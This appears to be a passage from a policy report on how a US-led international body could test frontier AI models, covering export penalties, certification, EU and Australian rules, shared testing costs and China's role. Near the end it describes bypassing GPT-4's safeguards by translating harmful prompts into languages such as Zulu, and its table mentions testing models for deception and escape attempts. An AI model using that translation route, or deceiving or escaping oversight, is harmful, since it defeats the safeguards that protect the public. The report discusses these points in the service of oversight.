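Suppose a penalty modelled on the FAA's let a country keep the AI models it already had but denied it new ones for 28 months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the country would fall about 33 points behind, further than GPT-4 was behind GPT-5. But its companies could still download open-weight models, the best of which have trailed the closed frontier by about eight points on average, so the gap would be closer to eight points than 33. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the United States would be sending customers to its main competitor. At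 a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, speakers said several firms were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable.

Eight points could still matter to a bank that needed the newest model to find flaws in its software. But withholding that model as a penalty would leave the bank more exposed to attackers, which seems at odds with a safety body's purpose.

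The offer of access also has to be believable. In June the State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models after the freeze on Fable. A government is unlikely to change its laws in return for access that the commerce secretary can end with a letter. The forum would need published grounds for suspending a country, a notice period, and a rule that existing services continue during a dispute.

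### Certifying countries

Under the certification scheme that Trager and his co-authors proposed in 2023, members could refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries, in addition to the import ban described earlier. The export ban would be easier to enforce than the import ban, and it would matter much more to a country that wanted to build large data centres than to one that only bought access to finished models.

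One proposed template is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It isn't based on a treaty, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks become more careful about dealing with them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being listed reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. This suggests that an international body can put pressure on non-members when private companies act on its findings. In AI, cloud companies and insurers could do what banks do in finance.

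The United States might have trouble getting certified itself. No federal law requires frontier developers to test their models, while the EU has binding rules. A strict certifier could hardly approve a country that relies on voluntary reviews. In aviation, the FAA judges other countries by standards that ICAO's members adopted together, and ICAO audits the United States too. A purely American rating of other countries' AI laws would lack the legitimacy that shared standards and outside audits provide.

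### What governments have said and done

The US government has rejected anything resembling a treaty organisation. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN in September 2025, CSIS reports. A year later, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and wouldn't allow it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

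He might still accept a US-led group. Pax Silica has 24 signatories, and at its June summit 34 countries joined the United States in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. They didn't agree to test anything, but the administration is clearly willing to organise groups of countries when it likes the purpose.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a suitable template at the G7 lunch when, according to Semafor, he compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board. The G20 created the board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney once chaired it. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but its members agree to review one another's progress. Karadeglija reports that by September Carney was talking to other leaders about a "technology stability" board for AI. The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, but Tanner and colleagues mention no decision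 to set up a standards forum.

OpenAI wants the United States to lead. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the country is well placed because its government has classified intelligence, secure computing and experts on cyber, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI repeated the call for American leadership on 21 September. In *AI policy window*, it also promises to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". It is therefore asking the United States to lead an effort that could slow or stop AI development, which the US president has promised not to allow.

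Also on 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Reports differ on how many countries signed, perhaps because the statement stayed open to new signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders, from 21 countries and the EU. The signatories want developers to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when models cross certain thresholds.

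The United States and China, which together have most of the frontier developers, were not on the list. Neither were France and Britain, whose AI Security Institute has several times CAISI's budget. The call creates no agency and sets no thresholds, so its main value for now is showing how many governments would like a say.

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei suggested starting smaller. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states evaluate frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

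### The rules already waiting abroad

A US-led body would be setting standards where some binding rules already exist. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, look for ways to make them misbehave, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model, but the Commission can demand documents, test the model, either itself or through experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

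Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $45 billion, like developer B in the budget example, the maximum would be $1.35 billion. An American developer can't avoid these rules by passing an American body's tests, although a good test report would help it show it had done the required work.

Australia's plan of 10 November would add a regulator, supported by the country's AI Safety Institute, that could impose "significant penalties". Besides the duties mentioned earlier, frontier developers would have to manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and adapt as standards change, Piper Alderman reports. The government hasn't set a start date or decided which companies the law would cover. Because it intends to follow changing standards, it could accept a US-led body's tests instead of inventing its own.

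### One model in three markets

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to release it in the United States, the EU and Australia on the same day. The US body is already reviewing models, and Australia has passed its law.

| Question | United States | European Union | Australia, as planned | Could they share the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover the model? | The body's ability threshold decides; state laws start at 10²⁶ | Yes, it is above 10²⁵ | No threshold yet | Only the compute figure |
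| Can it help with cyberattacks? | Held-out tests | Evaluation by the developer, which the Commission can check | Independent evaluation | Yes |
| Can it help with biological weapons? | Tests with the National Labs | As for cyber | As for cyber | Partly, since some results would be secret |
| Does it deceive or try to escape? | Simulated tasks | As for cyber | As for cyber | Yes, once testers agree on a method |
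| Do the safeguards work in local languages? | Mostly English | 24 official languages | Mostly English | Yes, with each country adding its own languages |
| Can thieves copy it? | Security inspection | Security duty | Security duty | Yes, with one inspection |
| May the developer release it? | The body or agency decides | Yes, but the Commission can step in later | Not yet settled | No |

Three separate reviews on the scale of the earlier example would take 36,000 runs. If the governments shared the work, the US body would do the full 12,000 runs, covering 40 combinations of behaviour and safeguards. After it had handed in its results, the EU and Australia would each pick four of the 40 combinations at random and repeat them in full. The total would be 14,400 runs, 60% fewer than for three separate reviews.

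If the US body had got ten of the 40 results badly wrong, each partner would have a 70% chance of picking at least one of them, and together they would have a 91% chance. Repeating a tenth of the runs in every test would cost the same but reveal much less, because 30 runs without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The language tests would also help the United States. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach got around GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of their harmful prompts by translating them into languages such as Zulu. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but attackers in the United States can still try this method with a translation program.

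Even with identical results, the three authorities could reach different decisions. If the EU wanted stronger safeguards, the developer could add them for European customers or release the model there later. Neither option would work for an open-weight model, because a copy published in the United States would reach Europe within minutes. Club members would have to agree on such models before release, or the most permissive member would in effect decide for everyone.

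After release, the developer would face different deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. New York's and California's deadlines span a similar range. Australia asks only that reports be made "rapidly". A single report within two days would meet nearly all of these deadlines.

Sharing incident reports between countries would be harder. An Australian government review recommended exploring limits on how officials may use what a company discloses about an incident. If Australia adopted such limits and then passed a report to the United States, the Federal Trade Commission might use it against the company, which would then be slower to report its next incident. Member countries would need to agree that a report's original limits still apply after it is shared.

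### Whether to include China

In May, Lehane supported a US-led body with China as a member, but after the G7 lunch in June he spoke of a forum for "different democratic countries". Separately, Washington and Beijing announced an AI dialogue in September and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise another exchange by or in November.

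Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). As far as the public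 knows, the summit produced no agreement on pre-release testing.

One argument for including China is its share of the technology. A UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues found that China had about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and the United States about 75%. A body without China could cover at most 85% of that computing power, and Chinese open-weight models would still reach users in every member country. American developers also cite Chinese competition as a reason not to wait. That argument would be much weaker if both countries had to follow the same rule.

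On the other side, a detailed test report can show an attacker where a model is weak, and some biological and cyber tests are themselves dangerous. China would learn about American models, while the United States couldn't yet be sure of detecting a secret Chinese training run. The two governments also have conflicting aims. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, analysts said Beijing was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own. Either government could easily use a testing agreement as leverage in a trade dispute.

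It is probably best to include China in only some of the work. It could join the incident channel, agree to narrow bans like the one on biological weapons, and discuss how to design a reliable test. The closer partners would keep the test questions and results among themselves. This would leave a gap in oversight, but the US and China wouldn't have to trust each other with their most sensitive information.

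China also has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it plans to base in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting where speakers said that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and saw the project as mainly for show. If the organization did start to set standards, a developer in India or Brazil might eventually have to satisfy two rival systems.

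### Following rules that others wrote

At the UN in 2025, China warned that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". China has its own reasons for saying this, but many developing countries share the concern. In the consultations for the UN's July dialogue on AI, governments' top priority was help with building their own skills and institutions, while most other groups' was safety. A poorer country may see safety tests as something rich countries want and that it must accept to get the help it asked for.

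The case for US leadership is convincing on technical questions, such as whether a model can break into a hospital's computers. A sound test protects a hospital in Nairobi whoever wrote it, and countries often borrow foreign technical standards because writing their own would be expensive. The case is less convincing for decisions about how much risk is acceptable or how many harmless requests the safeguards may block, because those are political choices and Kenyan voters have no influence over a board in Washington.

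The Financial Stability Board dealt with a similar complaint in 2011 by setting up six regional groups to consult countries outside its membership, but this didn't give those countries a vote. A US-led body could let every member vote on test methods and reporting rules, while each government kept the final decision on sales in its own market. Small countries would then have influence over the tests without the power to block a release in the United States, which the US government would not accept them having.

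A vote is of limited use to a country without experts, so the body could also train testers from partner countries. One-year placements for twenty testers would cost about $7 million at IFP's rate, or 3.5% of the example budget. The testers would return home able to check the body's work and dispute it when necessary.
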